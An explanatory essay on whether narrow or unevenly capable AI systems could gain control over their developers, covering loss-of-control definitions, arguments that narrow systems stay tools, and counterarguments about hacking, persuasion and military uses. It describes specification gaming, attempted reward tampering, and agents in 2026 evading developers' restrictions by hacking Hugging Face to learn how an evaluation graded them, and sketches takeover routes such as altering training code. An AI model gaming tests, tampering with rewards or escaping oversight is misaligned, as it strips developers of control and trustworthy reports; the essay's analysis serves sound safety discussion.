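# Could narrow AI systems gain control over their developers?

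## What a narrow AI system is, and what control over its developers would mean

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, ranking search results or telling animal species apart. Its usual opposite is general-purpose AI, which can attempt many kinds of task. The best-known general-purpose systems are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and can write essays, solve mathematical problems and produce code.

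The fear that people might lose control of their machines is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Later writers have disagreed about how capable such a machine would have to be. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers expect the danger only once AI is more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A system that excels at a few things and is poor at the rest falls somewhere between those two definitions. Whether it could come to control the laboratory that built it, or people more widely, depends a good deal on what "narrow" means and what counts as control.

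### Three things "narrow" can mean

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. The computer scientist Alan Bundy pointed out in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* that it could not even move the pieces on a physical board. Despite having only one skill, Deep Blue ranks at "virtuoso" level, meaning at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, on a scale by Morris and colleagues reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

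AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, is one level higher on that scale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates its predictions as more accurate than those of the most capable scientists. AlphaFold is narrow because its developers trained it on one task, but a system trained that way may be able to do other tasks too, so sources disagree about how to classify the AlphaFold family. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists AlphaFold as narrow AI, which it defines as excelling in one domain without being able to apply what it has learned to others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the later AlphaFold 3 among general-purpose systems, because researchers can adapt models that predict protein structure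 to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them. Both classifications are defensible, since AlphaFold 3 can do a much wider range of tasks than Deep Blue could, but all of them are within molecular biology.

People also use "narrow" for systems that were trained broadly but have uneven abilities. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, a language model that Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, plan a business, and rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It managed all three, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the business plan. However, its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, the next was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model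 identified neither problem until Mollick complained.

The usual word for this profile is "jagged", meaning that one system is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look similar. Rival models are strong and weak at different tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks while trailing Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

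The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are general-purpose models with uneven skills. By contrast, chess engines, protein predictors and much everyday software are weak learners with a single skill each. Confusing the two kinds leads to mistakes, because an experiment on a Go program is poor evidence about a language model with bad taste in web design, and vice versa. The word "narrow" is therefore most useful for systems that developers train on one task or a small family of tasks, and "jagged" for the uneven general-purpose models.

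### How systems acquire skills, and why the skills are uneven

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, or "weights", can change. In training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers of language models begin with pre-training, in which they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, and then move to post-training. This includes both fine-tuning on smaller, chosen datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others.

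Developers want their systems to generalise, which means performing well on inputs or in situations that differ from those in the training data. A system can generalise in one respect and fail to in another. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old location. The program could still navigate the level, but it had learned the wrong goal.

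Transfer occurs when training on one task changes a model's performance on another. Training a model to predict protein shapes, for example, can help it learn to predict where drugs bind. Transfer can also be harmful, and in the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, for example by creating files, browsing the web or delegating work to other agents. Agency and breadth are separate properties. The coin-collecting program was a narrow agent, while AlphaFold is not an agent because it returns a prediction and stops. A language model becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that lets it plan and use tools.

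"General" also needs a definition, and it need not involve any hidden quantity of intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) write f(t) for a model's performance on task t, scored from 0 to 1. They define the model's generality as the average of f(t) over the tasks it might meet, weighted by each task's probability. They also point out that the average alone is inadequate, because two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

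Why would a single model be so uneven? Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an answer that does not depend on any engineering fault. Imagine all tasks laid out along a line. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Because the truth wanders randomly between known points, even the best possible estimate gets worse with distance from them. For a task at x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

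(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

That is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Known points fall at random, so the gaps vary in length, and a task the model handles well can lie close to one it handles badly.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer but still leaves 80% of the walk on the longer ones. In the same way, a larger model can improve everywhere and stay jagged. This is a theoretical model with one dimension and convenient assumptions, and how far real skills rise together has to be measured. But it illustrates a point that matters for control,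 which is that weakness at one task is an unreliable guide to weakness at neighbouring tasks. A laboratory that sees its model miscount the objects in a photograph learns very little about whether it could find a flaw in the laboratory's security.

### Degrees of control

Control over developers is the power to determine what a laboratory does, or what it builds next, against its wishes and in a way it cannot easily reverse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding definition of loss of control, which is met once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. An erratic model could meet that definition without controlling anybody.

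The weakest thing someone might call control is influence over a decision. Suppose a coding model writes a very favorable test report, and its developers schedule a release earlier because of it. They still have authority over the release and can change their minds. Nearly every useful system has this kind of influence. For example, biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to help choose experiments.

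Unauthorised access to a laboratory's computers is more serious. A system that got into machines its developers had closed to it might copy its own weights or switch off the software that monitors it. The laboratory would have lost a safeguard, perhaps an important one, but the system would not thereby control its developers. The staff could still disconnect machines and restore backups, provided they noticed the intrusion.

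Shaping successor systems comes closer to the definition of control, because it directly affects what the laboratory builds next. A model that writes training code, selects data or grades the next model's outputs could pass on its own faults or objectives. This is harder to reverse than a break-in, because the damage is in the new model's weights, and the people who would have to undo it may not know it is there.

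The most extreme form of control is power that people cannot take back. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as the critical one, and adds that an impossible recovery need not mean extinction, though the resulting situation would last indefinitely. Stix and colleagues classify events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They call events that are easy to contain "deviation", events that are very damaging but possible to contain "bounded" loss of control, and events of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction, "strict" loss of control. A world in which everyone survived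 under the permanent direction of an AI system would fit awkwardly into that scheme, though it would plainly be control in the sense that matters here.

How far a system could get along this range depends on more than its skill. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Deep Blue could only output chess moves, so getting better at chess would not have let it open a file. But a mediocre agent that has an administrator's password does not need to be good at hacking.

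On some accounts, an AI system could be dangerous without being good at everything. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires that the system outperform the best humans on *some* set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. The system must also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve. Deep Blue does not meet these criteria, because skill at chess confers little power and it modeled only a chessboard. A model with uneven abilities might meet them despite being weak at many other tasks.

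### Who gains control, and how

If an employee uses a hacking model to take over their employer's computers, this is misuse, and the employee has gained control with the model as a tool. People might also direct a system to escape human control, whether from malice or because they believe it deserves freedom from restrictions. The other possibility is that the system acts against its developers without being asked to, because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that conflict with their intentions.

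Misalignment can have ordinary causes. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A demonstration that a model can break into a network bears equally on misuse and misalignment, because both require that skill. Only evidence about what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to attack bears on misalignment in particular.

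A system can also gain control by seizing it or because its developers come to depend on it. In a seizure, usually called active loss of control, the system works to get around human oversight. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties that would enable a seizure, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the evidence "weakly plausible". This rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The evidence covers general-purpose models up to mid-2025, mostly in artificial test settings, and does not cover single-task systems.

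Developers can lose control by becoming dependent on a system that does not oppose them, which is called passive loss of control. People hand over decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions grow so complex or opaque that checking them becomes impractical. This could happen with a narrow system. A laboratory might let a specialised program allocate its computing power for years, lose the staff who understood the job, and find that it could no longer take the job back without halting its research. The laboratory would have lost some of its power to decide, though whether the program would control it depends partly on how control is defined.

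### Four positions and five questions

On whether narrow or jagged systems could gain control over their developers, there are four main positions:

- Narrow systems stay tools, because skill in one domain does not bring the breadth or the aims that taking control would require.
- One dangerous skill is enough, because a system far better than people at something like hacking or persuasion could gain control despite being weak elsewhere.
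- Many specialised systems could take control together, even if none of them could do so alone.
- Narrow systems do not stay narrow, so their present limits give developers only temporary protection.

These positions part on five questions:

1. Do AI skills rise together across different tasks, or can one run far ahead of the rest?
2. Does training on one task change a system's behaviour on others, including tasks its developers never thought to test?
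3. Does unreliability protect developers, given that a takeover would probably need many steps to go right?
4. How far have skills in hacking and persuasion carried AI systems so far?
5. Could automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of designing and training better ones, turn a narrow skill into general ability before developers can adapt?

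## The case that narrow systems stay under their developers' control

Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and none has tried to take control of its developers. People who expect narrow systems to remain tools argue that this is because taking control of a laboratory is an unusually broad task, so a system that has learned only a narrow task cannot do it.

Even researchers who are very worried about advanced AI accept much of this case. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents could cause an irreversible loss of control. But they think systems for playing chess, predicting protein structures or detecting cancer in medical images are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

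### What taking control would require

Bengio and colleagues describe how a hostile superintelligent system might plan carefully while acquiring resources and skills, gain influence through manipulation, bribery or hacking, and finally disempower people. Controlling a single laboratory would be a smaller task, but it would use most of the same abilities. The table compares five of these abilities with their closest equivalents in a Go program.

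| Ability | Why control over a laboratory would need it | Nearest equivalent in a Go program |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the developers | The system must predict who might notice, object or switch it off | The opponent, who exists only as a source of stones |
| Long plans | Gaining and keeping power takes many steps, perhaps over months | Plans many moves deep, all of them about stones |
| Concealment | Developers who discover the attempt can stop it | None, since both players see the whole board |
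| Gaining resources | The system needs computing power, money, passwords or human helpers | Territory and captured stones |
| Recovery from setbacks | Staff will revoke access and restore backups | Comebacks from bad positions, but not from a closed program |

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, illustrates why the last column has so few entries. It takes the arrangement of stones on the board as input and outputs a choice of where to play next. Over millions of games, the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to make wins more likely. Knowing who works at Google DeepMind, or where the power switch is, would not have changed the result of any game, so training never favoured such knowledge. Even if the network had somehow acquired some, it could only have used it to choose where to place a stone.

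AlphaZero has a goal. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and the same reasoning applies to Go. They also argue that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, which is one reason they fear advanced agents. In principle, it would be useful in Go too, since a program can't win games while it is switched off. But a system can only guard against events it can represent, and AlphaZero represents only positions on the board, so it can't guard against being switched off.

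This is a strong argument about single-task systems with closed inputs and outputs. It does not apply to language models, so other arguments are needed to show that they too will stay under control. Language models are trained on text about laboratories, passwords and office politics, and people read and act on the messages they produce. They have at least a little of everything in the table.

### Flawed systems and overambitious plans

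One such argument is that early advanced AI systems will presumably have both bugs, like all complex software, and blind spots, like all people. Developers will fix the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its job, but they have little reason to look for others. Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, and this didn't hurt his chess. Similarly, a company selling a system that designs bridges will correct its mistakes about steel, but may never discover how badly it handles blackmail, because that doesn't affect its designs.

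Taking over a laboratory, let alone the world, would depend heavily on skills that nobody had debugged. There is no training set for running a secret conspiracy across several countries. Some steps might also need new technology. Many problems in physics and chemistry can't be calculated exactly, so the system would have to run experiments, which take time and which people might notice.

Sceptics conclude that there are two capability thresholds, a lower one for attempting a takeover and a higher one for succeeding. If they are far apart, many attempts will fail before one succeeds, and each failure will lead to tighter security and more safety research. Systems might even attack too early on purpose, because a system that expects a more powerful rival soon has little to gain by waiting. Errors can also accumulate in plans with many steps, though how much protection this offers depends on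 how often systems fail and whether they can recover.

This argument faces some good objections. A patient system that knew which of its skills were weak could avoid plans that relied on them, or get its developers to train the weaknesses away. Companies also want AI systems that are good at strategy, computer security, negotiation and running large organisations, so they will be debugging many of the abilities that a takeover needs.

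A very flawed system can also win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses fortresses, positions where the weaker side has set up a barrier that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish, one of the best chess engines, sometimes misjudges fortresses that a beginner can understand. Fortresses are rare, and Stockfish's developers test every change by having the engine play games against itself, so they have not made fixing this a priority. Stockfish still easily beats every human. The essay argues that an AI system that beats people at everything except one set of visual puzzles would likewise be "pretty capable of taking over the world".

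The chess engine Stockfish supports both sides of the argument. Its developers leave flaws alone when they rarely affect the score, but for the same reason those flaws are little help to an opponent. A flaw therefore protects people only if it would hinder a takeover. Almost every step of a takeover would require skills that a program for designing bridges or playing Go lacks. For a general-purpose model, the protection depends on which skills are weak, and developers may not know which those are.

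### Limiting what a system knows and can do

AlphaZero is ignorant of people by accident, as nobody designed it that way for safety. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could do something similar deliberately. They describe an AI system's agency as resting on three properties, each a matter of degree:

- affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system
- goal-directedness, meaning that it favours some outcomes over others
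- intelligence, which covers both knowledge and reasoning.

They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their example of missing affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

Developers would restrict what a narrow agent knows and what it can do. They could limit its knowledge by training it on a small dataset for one task, or on examples from a single domain written by a safe general-purpose model. They would choose a domain that wouldn't make the agent an expert in persuasion or hacking. They would also limit its actions to its job, so that a driving system could only drive and a drug-discovery system could only operate its laboratory robot. For extra safety, a separate AI system without goals of its own could estimate whether each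 proposed action might cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues think this would give "strong assurances" that the agent could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. But they allow that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, or that a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. For these reasons they consider a system with no agency at all safer still.

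The proposal is an argument and includes no experiment in which anyone built such an agent and tried to make it escape. Its logic is sound for driving and drug discovery, but narrowness protects developers only when the chosen skill is harmless. An agent trained solely to find holes in computer security would be as narrow as a driving system and would have exactly the expertise that the proposal tries to exclude.

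Developers also have a reason to prefer broad systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading systems are generalists because learning systems benefit enormously from exposure to many tasks and kinds of knowledge, which lets them reason by analogy across domains. Some narrow systems still outperform generalists at their own specialities, but on other tasks, a laboratory that kept its agents narrow would give up performance that its competitors could have.

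### Whether dangers would appear early and gradually

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on how organisations adopt an AI system than on what goes on inside it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that power has to rise with them, because people decide what a system is allowed to affect. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the thesis covers every kind of AI, so it applies to both Go programs and language models.

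If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption generally works this way, and that systems have to perform well in minor roles before anyone trusts them with major ones. A deceptive system could undermine this process by behaving well only until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

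They also warn against drawing conclusions from games. AlphaZero became superhuman within hours because its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement for more than two decades because each round had to be safe. They expect the need to learn from the real world to slow AI in the same way in most consequential work.

The continuity hypothesis is the idea that dangers will show up in small forms before large ones. Narayanan defended it in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, 2025). He assumes that every model could escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being hard. If weak models escape first, society can build up something like an immune system before strong ones escape.

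Narayanan gave three reasons for expecting continuity: progress is gradual by default, good measurement can make it more gradual, and without continuity, the case for costly precautions has the same structure as a case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. The third reason concerns what governments can justify, and it gives no grounds for thinking that warnings will come.

Cotra's main worry was that AI companies might use their systems mostly for AI research. The biggest advances would then happen inside the companies over a few years and seem sudden to everyone else. Narayanan thought this unlikely but agreed on what would count as evidence for it. Records from inside the companies would "substantially change" Narayanan's views if they showed AI systems doing the work of team leaders, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money.

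The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that AI will be adopted cautiously. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned. The reply also points out that gradual change can be fast, just as Mount Everest is dangerously steep to ski down even though every point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

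The reply's most important point about control over developers is that AI laboratories adopt new models faster than anyone else. A hospital may take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, but a laboratory is lightly regulated, has expert staff and can start using a new model the day training ends. The owners of the robot with the paperclips will only come to trust it in stages, whereas a laboratory may give a coding model access to its most sensitive software almost immediately.

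### Exploiting a task without understanding people

A system can thwart its developers without understanding them, though the list of abilities in the table might suggest otherwise. Specification gaming, discussed earlier as an ordinary cause of misalignment, is an example. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a well-known case in which developers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which it could earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, instead of heading for the finish line.

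The system did not need a model of the developers to do this. They had assumed that points and progress would go together, but the training algorithm responded only to points and found a way to earn them without corresponding progress. Stronger optimisation is more likely to find such loopholes. A narrow system can therefore behave in ways its designers did not intend without having any of the abilities in the table.

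The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that this kind of behaviour could do serious damage outside games. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) defines a hack as something a system's rules permit but its designers neither expected nor wanted. Tax codes and financial regulations are systems of rules too, and accountants have been finding hacks in them for generations. AI systems could do the same on a much larger scale, sometimes because people asked them to. Schneier is more worried about cases where nobody asks, because those hacks might go unnoticed.

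In 2015 Volkswagen was caught using software that recognised emissions tests and made its engines run differently during them, a cheat that had gone unnoticed for years. Human engineers did this knowingly. An AI system asked to design software that maximised performance and passed the test could arrive at the same trick without any concept of cheating, and the engineers might be delighted with the results. Schneier thinks this could happen because people never state their goals completely. They rely on the listener to fill in the rest, which a human colleague usually does and an AI system may not.

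The AI version of the Volkswagen story is hypothetical, and most of the cases Schneier documents are small. In one, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Still, the argument shows that a system can cause harm without hostile intentions, or any intentions at all.

Defenders of the position can accept all of this and reply that exploiting a rule is different from controlling the person who wrote it. The boat's developers could watch it going in circles, change the scoring and train it again. The vacuum cleaner's owner could add a sensor. Neither machine could prevent these changes or represent any reason to prevent them. Control over developers has to be hard to reverse, so a bug that someone can fix by editing a line of code does not count as control. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict,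 in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that agents like the boat-racing one will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

The reply works as long as whoever wrote the rule notices the problem and can fix it. The Volkswagen cheat survived for years because regulators did not notice it. If a narrow system graded a laboratory's new models and had learned to favour a feature that only looked like quality, the laboratory might build several generations of models on bad information. The grader would be shaping what the laboratory built, against the laboratory's wishes, without any plan to do so. It would still be more like a faulty instrument than something in control of the laboratory, since the staff could stop using it as soon as they understood what had happened.

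Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the scoring itself, is a different matter. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system with control over its own reward would have an incentive to stop people from taking that control back, and so to preserve itself and gain power. They note that one leading developer has already seen a model make unsuccessful attempts at reward tampering. But this was a language model. Placing stones does not give a Go program access to the code that counts its wins, and the program would have to know about people to keep them away from that code. To keep exploiting a rule while the rule's author tried to stop it, a system would need the abilities in the table.

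### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the normal-technology view. Several groups of AI agents got around their developers' restrictions during evaluations. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), which reviewed what the two had got wrong.

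They conceded that they had concentrated on the risks of widely deployed systems, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The concession is substantial because their 2025 argument relied on organisations testing systems in minor roles before trusting them with more. That protects nobody if organisations skip the precautions, and the incidents took place at the stage when the testing was supposed to happen.

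They also wrote that they had "underplayed the importance of jaggedness", and had therefore underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. If a model is clumsy at most real-world work, its average performance suggests that there is plenty of time, even while one of its skills is improving quickly. The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* argues that both predictions have already failed or soon will.

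Kapoor and Narayanan believe that the incidents support the continuity hypothesis. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and their behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm. The public reaction was fierce although the damage was fairly small. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that such methods will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in them. They would rather put additional money into these controls than into alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the right aims.

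There is evidence for continuity, but it is biased because agents that hid their traces well would not have made the news. It also comes only from general-purpose models, so it does not affect the argument about Go programs. For jagged models, the incidents count against the assumption that a system must be good at everything in the table before it can break out of its developers' limits.

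## The case that one dangerous skill is enough

The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 got in even though they were bad at covering their tracks. A system may not need every ability that a takeover involves if it is good enough at one to use it to get the others. Someone who could break into any computer could steal money to hire people with other skills, and someone who could talk anybody into anything could get passwords by asking for them.

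People worry about superintelligence because, by assumption, it would have whatever skills a takeover requires. A system with only those skills would be just as worrying. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, calls these skills "crucial capabilities" and argues that they could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. How skilled a system would have to be depends on the defences it faces and what it is connected to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a narrow capability can matter a great deal when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision.

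The leverage from one dangerous skill could cause damage, let some people dominate others, or let the system itself take control. Most arguments for this position establish one of the first two possibilities.

### Dangerous before it is general

Transformer's November 2025 article *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes the case most directly. It argues that if AI progress stays jagged, the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". In its main example, a malicious expert could develop a new bioweapon using a model with powerful biological capabilities but no general intelligence. It also mentions large-scale cyberattacks, help for amateurs building a dirty bomb, and the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides.

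Uneven progress implies that some skills will become superhuman before others, but not that the early ones will be dangerous. So far they have included chess and Go. Transformer also makes an exception for loss of control, which it lists among the risks that do depend on artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost everything humans can. On that view, a system with one dangerous skill could do serious harm but could not take control.

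The article states this exception without arguing for it and may concede too much. Carlsmith's 2021 conditions for dangerous power-seeking, described earlier, require less than full generality.

### Hacking

A system that could get into almost any computer would give whoever directed it money, secrets and processing power, and the ability to switch off services that other people depend on. Inside an AI laboratory, it could reach the code that trains new models and the software that monitors existing ones. A system could also plausibly learn hacking without learning other skills. An attempt to enter a machine usually either works or fails, so the training algorithm gets a clear signal, and developers can build as many practice networks as they like.

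Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws by itself, made the argument less hypothetical in spring 2026. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release and limited access to its staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that use the model for defence. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay published soon after, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted political disruption. Coups have succeeded with few soldiers and excellent timing, as long as nobody blocked the plotters. If armies come to rely on autonomous weapons, a small group of hackers could disable some of them and take over others during a constitutional crisis. Mythos is a general-purpose model with one very strong skill, so it is evidence about jagged systems but provides little evidence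 about single-task ones.

Access alone would not give an intruder control of a laboratory. The intruder would also have to know which machines mattered, keep its access while the security staff tried to remove it, and get people to obey orders that they had good reason to doubt. This requires what Sienicki and Sienicki call strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to revise plans when the first attempt fails, which they treat as distinct from skill at a technical task. A system that could only hack might stop a training run, but the staff would restart it.

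One kind of break-in needs less persistence, because a single change could shape later models long after the intruder had gone. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups might seize power with AI, a reader worried that a hacker could secretly alter a laboratory's training code or its model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. But the hacker in this scenario is a person. Someone has to decide what the later models should be like, and a system trained only to get into computers would have no preference between a loyal successor and a disloyal one.

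### Persuasion

People hold the passwords, sign the contracts and give the orders, so a system that could reliably change their minds could get almost anything without breaking in. There are three reasons to think that a narrow system could learn to manipulate them:

- Feedback is plentiful, because there are many people and they can react in detail.
- The task is fairly self-contained, because manipulating one person depends little on what is happening in the rest of the world.
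- The data stays valid, because human psychology changes slowly.

Such a system might be very good at emotional appeals to people who were off their guard, even if it couldn't out-argue a careful opponent. A political campaign could use a weak version on millions of voters. An interest group could aim a stronger version at particular politicians, though governments would be quickest to protect them. Detection software could look for the unusual behaviour the system would need to take over somebody's mind, even if nobody could tell an artificial face on a video call from a real one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expects slow progress, improving defences, and public reasoning that gets worse, but not massively.

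The three reasons apply much better to mass manipulation than to the kind that would win control of a laboratory. Vast numbers of people react to advertisements every day, but only a handful run leading AI companies, and it may take months to find out whether one of them has changed their mind. Persuading a chief executive also involves a board, investors, rivals, and colleagues who will notice if their boss starts acting strangely, so the task is not self-contained.

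*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the leaders of AI companies are the first and most obvious targets for a persuasive AI. They already expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else, they are biased in favour of things they helped create. Winning one of them over would be very useful to the AI, since the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. The essay cites users who have wrecked their lives under the influence of chatbots as evidence that people can be swayed, though it acknowledges that these users were probably more vulnerable than average.

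But the persuader imagined in the essay is a superintelligence with other abilities too. It chooses several promising humans, gives more help to those who make progress, and can wait years for a crisis. A system that could only persuade couldn't do any of this. One commenter asked what a persuader would do with its power if it couldn't run civilisation without humans, and how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing a set of values. Another replied that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace people, and then take over. This would require long-term planning, which is the ability in dispute.

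In a stranger scenario, a laboratory's staff program a persuasion tool, as a joke, to make people care about paperclips, and then try it on themselves. If it works, they will keep using and improving the tool because they now care about paperclips, and they will set out to conquer the world for the sake of paperclips. This is far-fetched, although people might well use such tools to strengthen beliefs they already hold. In principle, a tool that has no goals and does no planning could determine what a laboratory does. It is hard to say whether the staff would be acting against their wishes, because the tool would have changed those wishes.

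### Military planning and surveillance

The most ambitious argument for the power of narrow AI is that a nuclear superpower could use narrow systems to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The argument's historical model is the bombe, the electromechanical device that Alan Turing built to break the German Enigma cipher. The bombe had one skill, and it helped the Allies read enemy messages during the Second World War.

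A modern equivalent might locate all of a rival's nuclear weapons, find the codes that disable them, or calculate a first strike that the rival could not retaliate against. Intelligence agencies are the most likely places to build one, because they have money, secret data and mathematicians, and work for governments that already have arsenals. A state that had one might not have to fight, because a convincing demonstration could force its rivals to accept inspections. It could then set up a worldwide "AI police" to stop anyone from building a more dangerous system.

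Even the argument's supporters think a system is unlikely to learn military strategy in isolation without general AI, because the real world is too chaotic to model as precisely as the rules of Go. If people could describe nuclear war that precisely, the country with the better program would win. Surveillance is a more plausible dangerous skill for a narrow system, since recognising faces and voices is a narrow task with enormous amounts of data. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the spread of facial recognition and predictive policing has given states much more knowledge of, and power over, the people within their borders. It classes effects like this as risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely but are not catastrophes themselves.

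To turn these skills into domination, the state would probably need several kinds of narrow system at once, and its lead might last no more than a year. It would also have to know that it was ahead, because a government that only thought so could start a world war. The Allied codebreakers could tell they were ahead because the Germans kept using a cipher that they would have replaced if they could break such codes themselves.

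*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) instead ties a decisive advantage to superintelligence. In both accounts, domination requires a broad range of abilities. A superintelligence would have them itself, whereas a narrow program would add to the power of a state that already had soldiers, diplomats, factories and nuclear weapons. The bombe had no influence over what the Allies did with the messages it helped decrypt.

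### Catastrophe without agency

Carlsmith's 2021 conditions require the AI system itself to plan and to understand power. One objection is that people could do both for it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system whose goal is to make paperclips decides to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In a modified version, the system carries out tasks extremely well but can't plan strategically or understand its situation. A person who wants power breaks the scheme into steps, makes the difficult judgements and hides the operation. Everyone else permanently loses power, much as they would if the system had done the planning.

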